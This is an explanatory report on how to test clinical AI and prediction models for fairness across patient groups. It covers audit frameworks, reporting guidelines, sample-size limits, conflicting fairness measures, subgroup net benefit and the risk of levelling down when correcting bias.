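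Under HEAAL, a hospital does this work locally. The procedures follow eight decision points in the adoption of a tool. At the first two, staff identify existing inequities by reading the research on the disease, talking to clinicians and patients, and then checking the hospital's own past records for the same inequities. They use the findings to list disadvantaged groups. At the third, the hospital sets an equity objective, which can range from preventing any increase in an existing inequity to reducing it substantially. It then chooses a fairness measure that matches the objective and records its reasons.

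Some groups matter because of the task rather than the patient's background. Liu and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung. Many of these patients already have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and one model had learned to recognise the drain. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. It therefore performed worse for untreated patients, who had most to gain from it.

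### Test, then look for surprises

STANDING Together requires developers to report results, with margins of error, for each named group, so that readers can compare the groups with one another and with the whole population. If a group has no data, the developer should explain why. The framework also calls for tests in all other available groups, to catch performance gaps that nobody predicted.

Lekadir and colleagues name several measures a developer might use, including sensitivity and equalised odds, which requires sensitivity and the false positive rate each to be the same across groups. They do not say which to choose for a given tool.

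The medical algorithmic audit gives the most practical instructions for this stage. It has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors state what the tool is for, what effect it should have on care, and which outcomes would be unacceptable.
2. **Mapping.** They trace the path of a patient and of the data, and list what could go wrong. They score each risk, for example from 1 to 4 for severity and from 1 to 4 for frequency, and use the scores to decide what to examine first.
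3. **Collecting materials.** They gather the test data, descriptions of the training data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, access to the model.
4. **Testing.** They read through individual errors, compare subgroups, and try inputs designed to make the model fail.
5. **Reflection.** They decide what to change, write a report, share it with developers and users, and plan the next audit.

Reading individual errors can reveal a patient group that nobody had thought to define. Auditors of a model that detects hip fractures noticed that many of its errors involved patients with abnormal bones or joints. They then labelled all such cases in the data and found that the model was wrong in 50% of them, compared with 2.5% of cases overall.

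Liu and colleagues warn against treating subgroup results as final, because an auditor who compares many small groups will find some differences by chance. Subgroup tests are meant to find possible problems, which a larger sample should then confirm.

The frameworks differ on mathematical corrections for bias. Lekadir and colleagues want developers to test correction methods for any bias they find and to check the effect on accuracy. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such methods, because researchers still dispute their validity. They only require developers who use a correction method to document their reasons, the method and the result, including any difference in decision thresholds between groups.

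### Try the tool where it will be used

JustEFAB continues the evaluation after development because good results on old records do not show what will happen on a ward. During design, the team must treat conflicts between values as ethical decisions and give its reasons. For instance, a programmer should not decide alone whether to lower the decision threshold if doing so would find more cases in one group but cause more false alarms. A silent trial follows, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. After this trial, the tool enters a prospective clinical evaluation, which examines its effects on care.

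HEAAL follows a similar sequence. At the fourth decision point, the hospital works with the tool's users and members of disadvantaged groups to plan how the tool will fit into daily work. At the fifth, it tests the model separately for each group on past and current local data. The sixth covers training and communication, and the last two cover monitoring. If monitoring shows that the hospital isn't meeting its equity objectives, it must update the tool or take it out of service.

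HEAAL takes considerable effort to follow, with 37 procedures for an existing tool and 34 for a new one. Staff at Duke, the university health system where much of the team works, tried two drafts on an algorithm that predicts sepsis in children. The project manager found the second draft demanding but manageable. However, the test conditions were favourable because Duke had built the algorithm and had its own data scientists. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals buy most of their AI and that they themselves had not yet tested the framework on a purchased product.

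Hospitals that buy a tool depend on the supplier for access to the model. Liu and colleagues say developers should at least let a hospital run its own cases through the model and see the output. This reveals little about the model's inner workings, so it should not threaten trade secrets.

### Report the results

A model card is a short structured document that states a system's purpose, training data and performance. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group with members from health systems, universities, government and industry, published a draft card in 2024. Developers use it to report their steps to reduce bias and their results on usefulness, fairness and safety. They choose the fairness measure and state the goal. The coalition's draft guide from the same year places fairness checks at each stage of a tool's life, from defining the problem to monitoring.

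Other guidelines tell researchers what a scientific paper should contain, or help readers judge it. They differ in how much they require on fairness:

- **TRIPOD+AI** (2024) is a 27-item reporting guideline for studies that develop or test prediction models. Authors should describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups, explain any methods they used to address fairness, report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups, and discuss fairness when they interpret the results.
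- **PROBAST+AI** (2025) helps reviewers judge the quality of such studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, in four areas: participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Fairness is not an area of its own, so reviewers have to consider it within the others.
- **CONSORT-AI** (2020) adds 14 items to the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. None is specifically about fairness. Authors must report any analysis of the AI's errors or justify its absence, but a trial can comply without giving results by ethnicity.
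- **STARD-AI** (2025), for studies of diagnostic accuracy, asks authors to address algorithmic bias and fairness.

The newer guidelines give fairness more space than CONSORT-AI does. But reporting guidelines cover only how a study is described, so a paper can comply fully even if it reports a large gap between patient groups.

### A sepsis alert from start to finish

Suppose a hospital team is building an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in adults on general wards. The team would follow these steps, which combine the proposed frameworks. The figures are invented.

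**Purpose and label.** The alert should prompt a nurse to examine the patient, so treatment starts sooner. The team plans to use recorded sepsis diagnoses as the label. Doctors may have missed sepsis more often in some groups, so the team also has clinicians review a sample of records from patients without the diagnosis.

After reading the research and talking to nurses and former patients, the team names five groups: patients over 80, patients who recently gave birth, patients with weakened immune systems, patients with darker skin (because the model uses pulse oximeter readings) and patients who need an interpreter. It documents how many sepsis cases the data contains for each group.

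**Objective.** Clinicians, managers and patient representatives agree that the alert must find at least 70% of cases in every named group, and they write this target down before anyone sees the results. None of the frameworks specifies the 70% figure.

The test data contains 1,000 cases of sepsis, and the alert detects 820 of them (82%). It detects 52 of the 80 cases among patients who need an interpreter (65%, with a margin of error from about 55% to 75%) and 768 of the 920 cases among everyone else (83%). In each of the other four groups, it detects more than 70% of cases.

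For the error analysis, the team reads the records of the 28 patients who needed an interpreter and whom the alert missed. In 19 of them, the field for new confusion, a warning sign of sepsis, is blank. Nurses check for confusion by talking to the patient, and often no interpreter was present. The team then looks at all patients with a blank field and finds that the alert also misses many from a group nobody had named, patients who know the local language but cannot talk, for example after a stroke.

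**Changes.** The hospital arranges telephone interpreting for nursing checks, and the team retrains the model to depend less on the confusion field.

In a six-month **silent trial**, the new version runs on current patients without showing alerts. It finds 31 of 40 cases (78%) among patients who need an interpreter. This meets the objective, but the margin of error runs from about 65% to 90%, so the true figure could be below 70%.

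**Limited launch and monitoring.** Because of this uncertainty, the hospital starts with two wards. It tracks the alert's sensitivity and the time to treatment in each group, and decides in advance when to switch the alert off. The model card reports both the first and second results, and states that there were too few cases to judge the alert in patients who cannot talk.

The most useful discovery here came from reading 28 records. This required staff with time to read them and a record of who needed an interpreter, but no advanced statistics.

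### What counts as passing?

| Framework | Who must act | Stage | Which groups | Measure or pass mark | If the tool does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Dataset curators and developers | Data collection to monitoring | Groups at risk in the tool's context, then any others available | Neither | Report the risk and plan how to monitor, manage and reduce it |
| FUTURE-AI, Lekadir and colleagues | Mainly developers | Design to monitoring | Chosen for each tool, with examples | Several measures suggested; "highly similar" performance, with no number | Test corrections and report remaining bias |
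| Medical algorithmic audit, Liu and colleagues | Developers and hospitals, ideally together | Before and during use | Patient groups, task-specific groups and groups found through errors | Local minimum levels suggested as an option | Change, restrict or withdraw the tool |
| JustEFAB | Developers, hospitals and ethics reviewers | Design to clinical evaluation | Chosen for each tool | Chosen through ethical deliberation | Depends on that deliberation |
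| HEAAL, Kim and colleagues | Hospitals | Choice of problem to monitoring | Groups disadvantaged locally | Hospital sets its own objective and measure | Update or decommission |
| Coalition for Health AI card | Developers | Supply to hospitals | Developer's choice | Developer states its own goal | Buyer decides |
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers | Publication | Key subgroups, such as sociodemographic ones | Neither | Nothing beyond reporting |
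| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers of studies | Appraisal | None prescribed | Rates the study rather than the tool | Lower confidence in the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Trial researchers | Publication | None prescribed | Neither | Nothing beyond reporting |

The pass mark is missing partly because of how experts reach consensus. A large group can agree that developers should measure gaps far more easily than it can agree on a limit, such as five percentage points. During the FUTURE-AI process, the organisers discarded the proposals that drew the most criticism, which were mainly those that prescribed specific methods. Kim and colleagues had earlier interviewed 89 people, including 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, and found no agreement on the best way to assess a tool's effect on health inequity.

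There are also good reasons not to set one acceptable gap for every tool. A gap that is tolerable in a scheduling tool may be deadly in a sepsis alert. A tool can also pass a fairness test and still do harm. Kim and colleagues cite an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments. The clinic planned to double-book those patients, which would have worsened inequity.

Faulty labels can also create a false gap. Doctors underdiagnose peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs) in some disadvantaged groups, so a model that flags undiagnosed patients in those groups will look worse than it is. The apparently unfair model could reduce inequity if the hospital examines everyone it flags.

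These objections to a single threshold for all tools don't apply to a threshold set for each tool, before testing, by people who know how the hospital will use it. HEAAL's equity objectives work this way, as do the "hard stop thresholds" that Liu and colleagues borrow from other medical devices. If performance falls below the agreed level, the hospital immediately stops using the tool. Deciding in advance helps because a team that has spent two years on a tool will find it easy to call any gap acceptable.

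### Should evaluation be compulsory?

All these frameworks are voluntary unless a regulator, journal, funder or buyer adopts them. Shabani and Rahimzadeh (2025), in *Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review*, argue that the regulators who approve medical devices should examine fairness as part of their review. They reason that regulators must already ensure a device is safe and effective for its intended patients, and that unrepresentative data can make it unsafe or ineffective for some of them. Yet regulators, they say, do not explicitly consider fairness when judging the evidence. Research ethics boards and the committees that control access to health data examine how researchers collect and use data, but regulators rarely see their reviews. The paper outlines three possible designs for adding a fairness checkpoint to the existing regulatory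 review.

Making equity assessment compulsory would remove a disadvantage that careful organisations now face. Kim and colleagues point out that a hospital that assesses equity spends much more than one that doesn't. They fear that, without financial support, hospitals worried about discrimination will avoid AI altogether, even when a tool could improve care. They suggest that insurers and public programmes pay more for tools that have shown progress on equity.

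A checkpoint needs a standard, but Shabani and Rahimzadeh themselves observe that no uniform definition of fairness exists for medical devices. Technical researchers often look for equal statistical results, while clinicians want care that allows for real differences in patients' biology and circumstances. A regulator could avoid choosing a definition by requiring only that companies submit results by group. Such a disclosure rule would help buyers, but a device with a large gap in results between groups could still pass. To refuse such a device, the regulator would have to make the decision that the expert groups left open.

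A check before approval would also not be enough. Kim and colleagues argue that each hospital should repeat the assessment, because the same tool may reduce inequity in one place and increase it in another. It is unclear who would do this work. The FUTURE-AI experts considered recommending that outside parties carry out clinical evaluations but rejected the idea as impractical on a large scale, especially where resources are short. The Coalition for Health AI, which Shabani and Rahimzadeh quote, has raised the possibility of dedicated testing bodies that could certify tools.

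Regulators could reasonably require developers to report subgroup results before approval, since developers already hold the data, and leave hospitals to judge local effects with outside support. Small developers would still need help. Alderman and colleagues concede that small teams may lack the time and money to follow their recommendations, and they ask funders to cover the cost.

### The trouble with checklists

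Most of these frameworks are lists of tasks, and their creators are uneasy with this format. Alderman and colleagues want "culture change rather than checklists", and ask users to answer each item with a reflective statement instead of a yes or no and to treat an admitted limitation as a strength. Kim and colleagues worry that a hospital could use HEAAL as a "rubber stamp", choosing a patient population or set of analyses that gives favorable results so that it appears committed to equity while changing little.

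People who have to carry out an evaluation tend to want more precise instructions. A general request to reflect is hard to schedule, and a busy team can meet it by writing a paragraph about its good intentions. When Duke's data scientists tried the first draft of HEAAL, they asked for it to specify the staff and resources each procedure needed, and whose approval to seek where the instruction was only to "engage" people.

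A checklist reminds people of steps they would otherwise forget and lets a buyer compare two products on the same points. It is more useful when its items are hard to answer without doing the test, such as a request for the sensitivity in each named group, the number of cases and the margin of error. A question like "Have you considered bias?" can be ticked off without any testing. To deter selective reporting, Kim and colleagues propose independent registries like those for clinical trials. A hospital would register its planned assessment before starting, so outsiders could see any later departure from it.

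## Why is it hard to measure whether a model is fair?

A fairness evaluation needs far more patients than an evaluation of average performance, because the margin of error for each group depends on how many of its members have the disease. Larger datasets would not solve every problem, because databases classify ethnicity in different ways, common measures of fairness conflict with one another, and even the best possible model can perform differently in two groups.

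### Too few cases

Suppose a developer tests a model on 2,000 patients, 5% of whom have the disease. If a minority group makes up 10% of the patients and has the same rate of disease, the test includes only 10 minority patients who have it.

| | Cases | Found | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 | 81 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| Minority | 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |

The intervals show which true values are reasonably compatible with each result. They are calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small samples and which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) also uses. The minority's interval is so wide that it covers nearly all of the majority's. If the true sensitivity were 90% in both groups, the model would still miss two or more of the ten minority cases about a quarter of the time. Conversely, if the true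 sensitivity were only 70% in the minority, the model would still find nine or ten of the ten cases about 15% of the time, and the developer would see no gap.

The minority group has 200 patients in this test, but only the 10 with the disease count towards the estimate of sensitivity. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN*, which tests a fairness audit on synthetic data, that the effective sample size for a sensitivity gap is the number of cases in the smaller group. Real test sets have the same problem. *One Size Fits None* (2025) evaluates a mortality model on 3,099 patients, 359 of whom died, and reports wide uncertainty intervals for many of the smaller groups.

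A developer needs about 200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in sensitivity between 90% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. Every 1,000 patients yield five minority cases, so collecting 200 takes about 40,000 patients. Because the majority supplies nine times as many cases, its sensitivity is known precisely, and roughly 100 to 135 minority cases are enough, depending on the formula. Collecting those still takes 20,000 to 27,000 patients, at least ten times as many as in the original test. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% would take nearly 700 cases per group.

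Measuring calibration also requires large samples. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. They prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. For one that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with Covid-19, they calculate that 949 patients are needed, including 408 who deteriorate. They also simulated 100 studies, each testing a perfectly calibrated model on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed rate ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. These sample sizes are for whole populations, and Riley and colleagues found many published studies too small even for that. To get equally precise calibration results for every group, a developer needs a sample of roughly this size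 from each.

### Crossing sex, ethnicity and age

A model could do well enough for women, for Black patients and for older patients, and still fail older Black women. Detecting this requires testing combinations of attributes, which quickly reduces the number of cases in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. The 100 cases in the example would average 2.5 per combination, and the minority's 10 cases would be spread over eight combinations.

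Even a large dataset can have too few cases to compare models reliably within narrowly defined patient groups. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict death in intensive care, using test data from about 50,650 admissions. The data were sufficient to reliably reveal a difference between the models in 75.0% of groups defined by one attribute, 31.3% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. Measuring a gap between groups is a different comparison, but it runs short of cases in the same way.

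Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. If a developer runs 40 independent comparisons at the 5% level on a model with no gaps, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap is 87%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies the usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. But a stricter test needs more data. With 40 comparisons, detecting a gap between 90% and 80% takes about 420 cases per group instead of 200.

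*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a model finds 60% of cases overall but misses all three cases in one group. This is the worst possible result for that group, but chance alone would produce it 6.4% of the time, so a test at the 5% significance level would not count it as a gap. Small samples can also make a difference appear where none exists. In Bonsu's simulations of groups of 25 patients, the procedure for comparing two models detected a difference 60.6% of the time when the models performed equally well.

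An audit that finds no gap is therefore hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues list three possible explanations: there is no gap, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for a gap to be detected. In their synthetic data, which covered 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, the size of a characteristic's gap was only loosely correlated with how often it was significant (a rank correlation of 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the sample.

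*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved rather than fair, and reporting its size and the smallest gap the test could have found. The evaluator can then collect more data or pool similar groups, though pooling can hide the difference that prompted interest in the smaller group. If harm is suspected, the evaluator can examine how the model reaches its decisions and which features it uses.

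### Who belongs to which group?

An evaluator with data on enough patients must still know which group each patient belongs to. Some countries keep no ethnicity data in their national health databases, some laws restrict collecting it, and records for underserved patients are more often incomplete. If ethnicity is missing mainly for people who rarely see a doctor, and the model also performs worst for them, excluding them from the test will hide part of the performance gap between groups.

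Even where databases do record ethnicity, they often use different categories. The two American intensive care databases in Bonsu's study labelled ethnicity differently. Bonsu merged the labels into broader categories, put patients with no recorded ethnicity under "Unknown/Other", and acknowledged that some misclassification might remain. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, cite a count of 14 racial classification schemes in 60 papers from a leading fairness conference. None of the schemes matched the US census's. They also cite research by Jaime and Kern (2024) in which small changes of definition could double the measured disparity.

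Random errors in recording patients' groups tend to shrink the measured gap in a model's performance between those groups. Suppose a model finds 90% of 900 cases in group A and 70% of 100 cases in group B. If staff record 30 of the cases from each group as belonging to the other, the model's apparent sensitivity in group B rises to 76%, because 30 of the 100 cases recorded there are from group A. Apparent sensitivity in group A barely changes, at 89.3%, so the measured gap falls from 20 percentage points to about 13. Errors that are not random can make the gap look either larger or smaller.

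Research cohorts can have much more complete ethnicity records. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2024) analysed 477,558 participants from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and only 0.3% lacked ethnicity data. But 94.3% were white and only 1.6% were Black, so good records did not solve the problem of small groups.

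Researchers can also estimate missing ethnicity from census data, but this adds errors. Other methods search for patients the model serves badly without using any group labels. These may find a cluster of patients that nobody can describe in terms a hospital could act on.

### Which groups do researchers compare?

Researchers mostly choose familiar groups when they measure fairness. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of group fairness in healthcare AI, published between 2020 and 2024, and recorded how each defined its groups.

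| Basis for the groups | Studies | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 66 (90%) | Sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%), age (36%) |
| Socioeconomic | 14 (19%) | Insurance (8%), income (7%), education (7%) |
| Clinical | 10 (14%) | Disease status (4%) |
| Hospital or equipment | 4 (5%) | Hospital location (3%) |

The studies examined age much less often than sex or ethnicity, although nearly every medical record includes it. The sample came from one database, and the search required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it represents researchers who were already trying to reduce bias. Developers in general may examine fewer groups.

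The same team interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford Health Care. One identifies laboratory tests that doctors could skip because the result is unlikely to change, another looks for a rare heart condition in electrocardiograms, and a third predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Interviewees expected 11 groups to be at risk of harm, mostly defined by clinical or socioeconomic circumstances. All three tools came from one institution, and the interviews did not measure whether the tools performed worse for these groups.

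Also testing the groups that interviews identify is statistically difficult, because each one adds another comparison, often in a small group that nobody has recorded. A developer with limited data has to choose a few groups where a gap is plausible and would do serious harm, and treat any other gaps that appear in the data as possibilities to investigate further.

### Sixty-two measures

The developer must also decide what to compare. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 papers and found 62 measures of fairness, only 18 of them designed for healthcare. The table gives the paper's advice.

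| What the measure compares | Number | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or flags, regardless of who has the disease | 15 | Mostly caution; suitable only if the groups should have the same risk |
| Ranking of sick patients above healthy ones, as with AUC | 11 | Equal AUC recommended alongside a calibration measure; most others inadvisable |
| Calibration | 5 | Caution; add a calibration plot for each group |
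| Overall error in the predicted risks | 5 | Caution; hard to interpret |
| Particular errors at one decision threshold, such as missed cases | 18 | Caution for simple measures reported in pairs; combined measures inadvisable |
| Overall accuracy at one threshold | 7 | Inadvisable, because it treats all errors alike |
| Clinical benefit | 1 | Recommended if the benefit lies mainly in true negatives |

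Matos and colleagues advise against equalised odds because it combines sensitivity and the false positive rate, which makes the result hard to interpret. The FUTURE-AI framework suggests equalised odds, so a developer who follows one expert source could go against another.

Matos and colleagues also doubt that equal performance across groups is the right target. A 0.10 gap between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical consequences from the same gap between 0.70 and 0.60. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group. Their ratings of the measures are expert judgements, and they did not test how the measures behave on real data. They also list the sample size needed for a fairness evaluation as an open question.

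### Measures that cannot all be equal

Some measures conflict for mathematical reasons. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. If p is the prevalence, meaning the share of all patients who have the condition, then:

**false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity**

The formula follows from counting patients. Prevalence (p) times sensitivity is the share of all patients who are correctly flagged. For each of them, the model also flags an average of (1 − PPV)/PPV healthy patients, so multiplying by this ratio gives the share of all patients who are wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the healthy share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

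Take two groups of 3,000 patients, with a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 60% in both.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 600 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 480 | 240 |
| All flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 320 of 2,400 | 160 of 2,700 |
| False positive rate | 13.3% | 5.9% |

A healthy patient in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the second. The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5.9%, but if sensitivity stayed at 80%, that group's PPV would rise to 77%. A patient with an alert would then have a different probability of disease depending on their group.

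So when prevalence differs, sensitivity, PPV and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across groups, unless the model raises no false alarms or finds no cases. A developer can still equalise two of the three. The unavoidable difference is also small when prevalences are close. At 10% and 11%, the false positive rates in the example would be 5.9% and 6.6%. If a model finds 80% of cases in one group and 60% in another, the formula does not justify that gap, because the developer could have made sensitivity equal by accepting somewhat worse results on the other two measures.

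### Gaps without a defect

A gap between groups can appear even if a model is as good as the available information allows. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 40%, both figures are exactly right in each group, and the model flags patients whose risk is above 20%.

| | Patients at 10% risk | Patients at 40% risk | Cases | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 250 | 200 | 80% |
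| Group B | 800 | 200 | 160 | 80 | 50% |

The model treats patients with the same risk identically, whatever their group. But the two groups differ in case mix, which is the spread of risk and illness among their patients. Half of the cases in group B occur in patients who looked healthy, so the model's sensitivity is lower there.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model normally performs unequally across groups. They analysed six ways groups can differ, such as in their characteristics, how common the disease is or the signs it produces. The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of the six cases, even with larger or more representative datasets.

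Pfohl and colleagues propose weighting the whole population so that its mix of patients matches that of the group being evaluated, and then comparing performance. If everyone in the example is weighted to match group B, with 80% of patients at low risk, sensitivity is 50% in both the weighted population and group B, so the gap disappears. They tried the method on simulated data and on American census data. In the census data, other characteristics explained much of the performance difference between racial groups when the task was to predict income, but less when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance.

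Matching on illness can also hide a model's flaws. If a developer trained on too few patients with a certain illness, the model may do badly for them in every group. Matching then makes a gap between groups disappear, even though better training would have narrowed it. The choice of what to match on also depends on assumptions about causes, which may not be possible to check from the data alone.

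Gaps also arise when measurements are noisier for one group. Roy and colleagues cite a study of pulse oximeters by Sjoding and colleagues (2020), which found that dangerously low oxygen missed by the device was three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. A model that relies on these readings gets worse information about Black patients, and retraining it on the same readings cannot fully correct this. A disease may also produce subtler signs in one group, which makes the task harder for any model or doctor.

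Automatic methods for finding the cause of a gap are fragile. Roy and colleagues tested a method that checks whether a model relies on features closely tied to group membership. It classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. But when they gave it the wrong list of features, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the cause, and it gave no warning that it had failed.

A gap between groups can hurt patients even when the model did not cause it, because half of the cases in group B still go unflagged. Equal results do not show that a model is fair, because differences in case mix can cancel out a real defect and a biased label can hide one.

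### Measuring benefit instead

Subgroup net benefit, the one measure of clinical benefit that Matos and colleagues found, addresses some of these problems by estimating how much good a model does in each group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues define it as:

**subgroup net benefit = (1 − p) + λ × (TP − w × FP)/N**

Here N is the number of patients in the group, TP the number correctly flagged and FP the number of false alarms. The first term, 1 − p, is the share of patients without the disease, so it reflects how healthy the group was before anyone used the model. The weight w is t/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. With a threshold of 20%, w is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out the benefit of one correct alert. The treatment effect, λ, ranges from 0 if treatment is useless to 1 if it removes the harm entirely.

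Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, with t = 20% and λ = 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Found | 80 | 120 |
| False alarms | 120 | 160 |
| Net benefit without the model | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Gain from the model | 0.5 × (80 − 30)/1,000 = 0.025 | 0.5 × (120 − 40)/1,000 = 0.040 |
| Net benefit with the model | 0.925 | 0.840 |

The model's sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, so it would be judged unfair to group B in a standard comparison. Yet group B gains more from the model because more of its members are ill, and the difference in health between the groups narrows from 0.100 to 0.085. Both findings are correct, because the model reduces inequality but could reduce it further by detecting more of the cases in group B.

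Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme. Without a model, net benefit per 10,000 people was 9,801 in the white group and 9,380 in the Asian group. With a model that used ethnicity as a predictor, the figures were 9,808 and 9,435, which narrowed the gap by 48. A model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian participants and benefited them less. Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap, by 25, which would look like an improvement if only the gap were measured, but it made both groups worse off.

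The main weakness of subgroup net benefit is that it estimates benefit from assumptions, without observing what happens to patients. The result can depend on which threshold and treatment effect the evaluator chooses. If treatment helped patients in group B half as much because they had trouble attending appointments, λ would be 0.25 for that group. Their gain would fall to 0.020, less than group A's, and the model would widen the difference in health between the groups.

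Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not correct for unequal measurement errors. A group whose disease often goes undiagnosed will look healthier than it is, which raises its score. Matos and colleagues want the measure tested more before people rely on it. The measure needs as much data as the older ones. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues had nearly half a million participants and still report that some of their groups were too small for precise estimates.

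## What should happen when a test finds a gap?

A developer or hospital that finds a performance gap can try to repair the model, change how staff use it, or stop using it for some or all patients. The right choice depends on what caused the gap and on the care patients would get without the tool. Mathematical corrections often close gaps on stored data, but some do this by making the model worse for everyone, and the improvement may not hold at another hospital. Hardly any studies have measured whether patients are healthier as a result.

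### Start with the cause

A remedy for one cause of a gap may do nothing about another. Petersen pairs causes of unequal performance with remedies:

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Labels are wrong more often in one group | Collect better labels, or train the model to predict something else |
| The same signs mean different risks in different groups | Train a separate model for each group, or add information that explains the difference |
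| The model is too simple to capture the pattern in one group | Use a more flexible model |
| A flexible model has learned from too few patients in one group | Collect more data from that group |

Correcting the label in the care-management algorithm was a repair of this kind, because it removed the cause of the gap and left the rest of the model alone.

Collecting more data is the least controversial remedy, since it can help one group without taking anything from another, but Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025) warn in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* that it may take years or even decades. In the United States, for example, about 30 light-skinned patients get melanoma, a skin cancer, for every dark-skinned patient who does, so researchers who recorded every case would see about 6,000 melanomas in light-skinned patients before they had 200 in dark-skinned ones.

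### Corrections and levelling down

Developers who cannot get better data can change how the model uses the data they have. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* sorts the methods by when developers use them. Before training, developers can reweight the data so that each patient from a small group counts for more. If group B supplies a tenth of the patients, counting each of them nine times gives both groups equal influence. Reweighting adds no new information, though, and the model may learn the peculiarities of those few patients.

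During training, developers can add a penalty for inequality, so that the model minimises its prediction error plus some multiple of the gap between groups. After training, they can adjust the decision thresholds.

A penalty of this kind shrinks just as much when the model gets worse in group A as when it improves in group B. Closing a gap by making the system worse for the group it served best is called levelling down. The tool in the earlier example finds 92% of 900 cases in group A and 70% of 100 cases in group B. The table compares three hypothetical ways to make its sensitivity equal across the two groups.

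| | Group A | Group B | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 92% | 70% | 72 + 30 = 102 |
| Discard some correct alerts in group A | 70% | 70% | 270 + 30 = 300 |
| Retrain with a penalty that harms both groups | 68% | 68% | 288 + 32 = 320 |
| Lower the decision threshold for group B | 92% | 92% | 72 + 8 = 80 |

All three changes reduce the gap to zero, so a test that measures only the gap would give them the same score. Discarding alerts leaves 198 more patients in group A undiagnosed and helps nobody in group B.

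*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls losses like these, which bring no gain to the worse-off group, "levelling down" and questions whether anything could justify them. The objection is weaker when a tool allocates scarce places, because a place that one patient loses goes to another. In diagnosis, missing a cancer in group A does not benefit anyone in group B. Petersen considers levelling down particularly questionable in medicine and concludes that this rules out many popular correction methods.

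Leveling down appears to be common. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) reports that researchers have found it in many popular fairness methods, in both image recognition and language processing. Those findings come from general tasks, so they do not show how often it happens with tools in hospitals.

### Corrections that do not travel

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether corrections still work when a model moves to another hospital. The team trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four findings (a healthy X-ray, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart), four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and race with sex), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points.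 Five other X-ray datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam, stood in for new hospitals. The team also trained models on skin and eye images.

Earlier research had shown that models can infer a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray. To measure how much of this information a disease model contained, Yang and colleagues froze what it had learned and trained only a new final step to predict the patient's group. Models that contained more demographic information had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that identified healthy X-rays, and 0.59 for sex in models that detected collapsed lungs. These correlations do not prove that the information caused the gaps, and Yang and colleagues note that a model may contain the information without using it.

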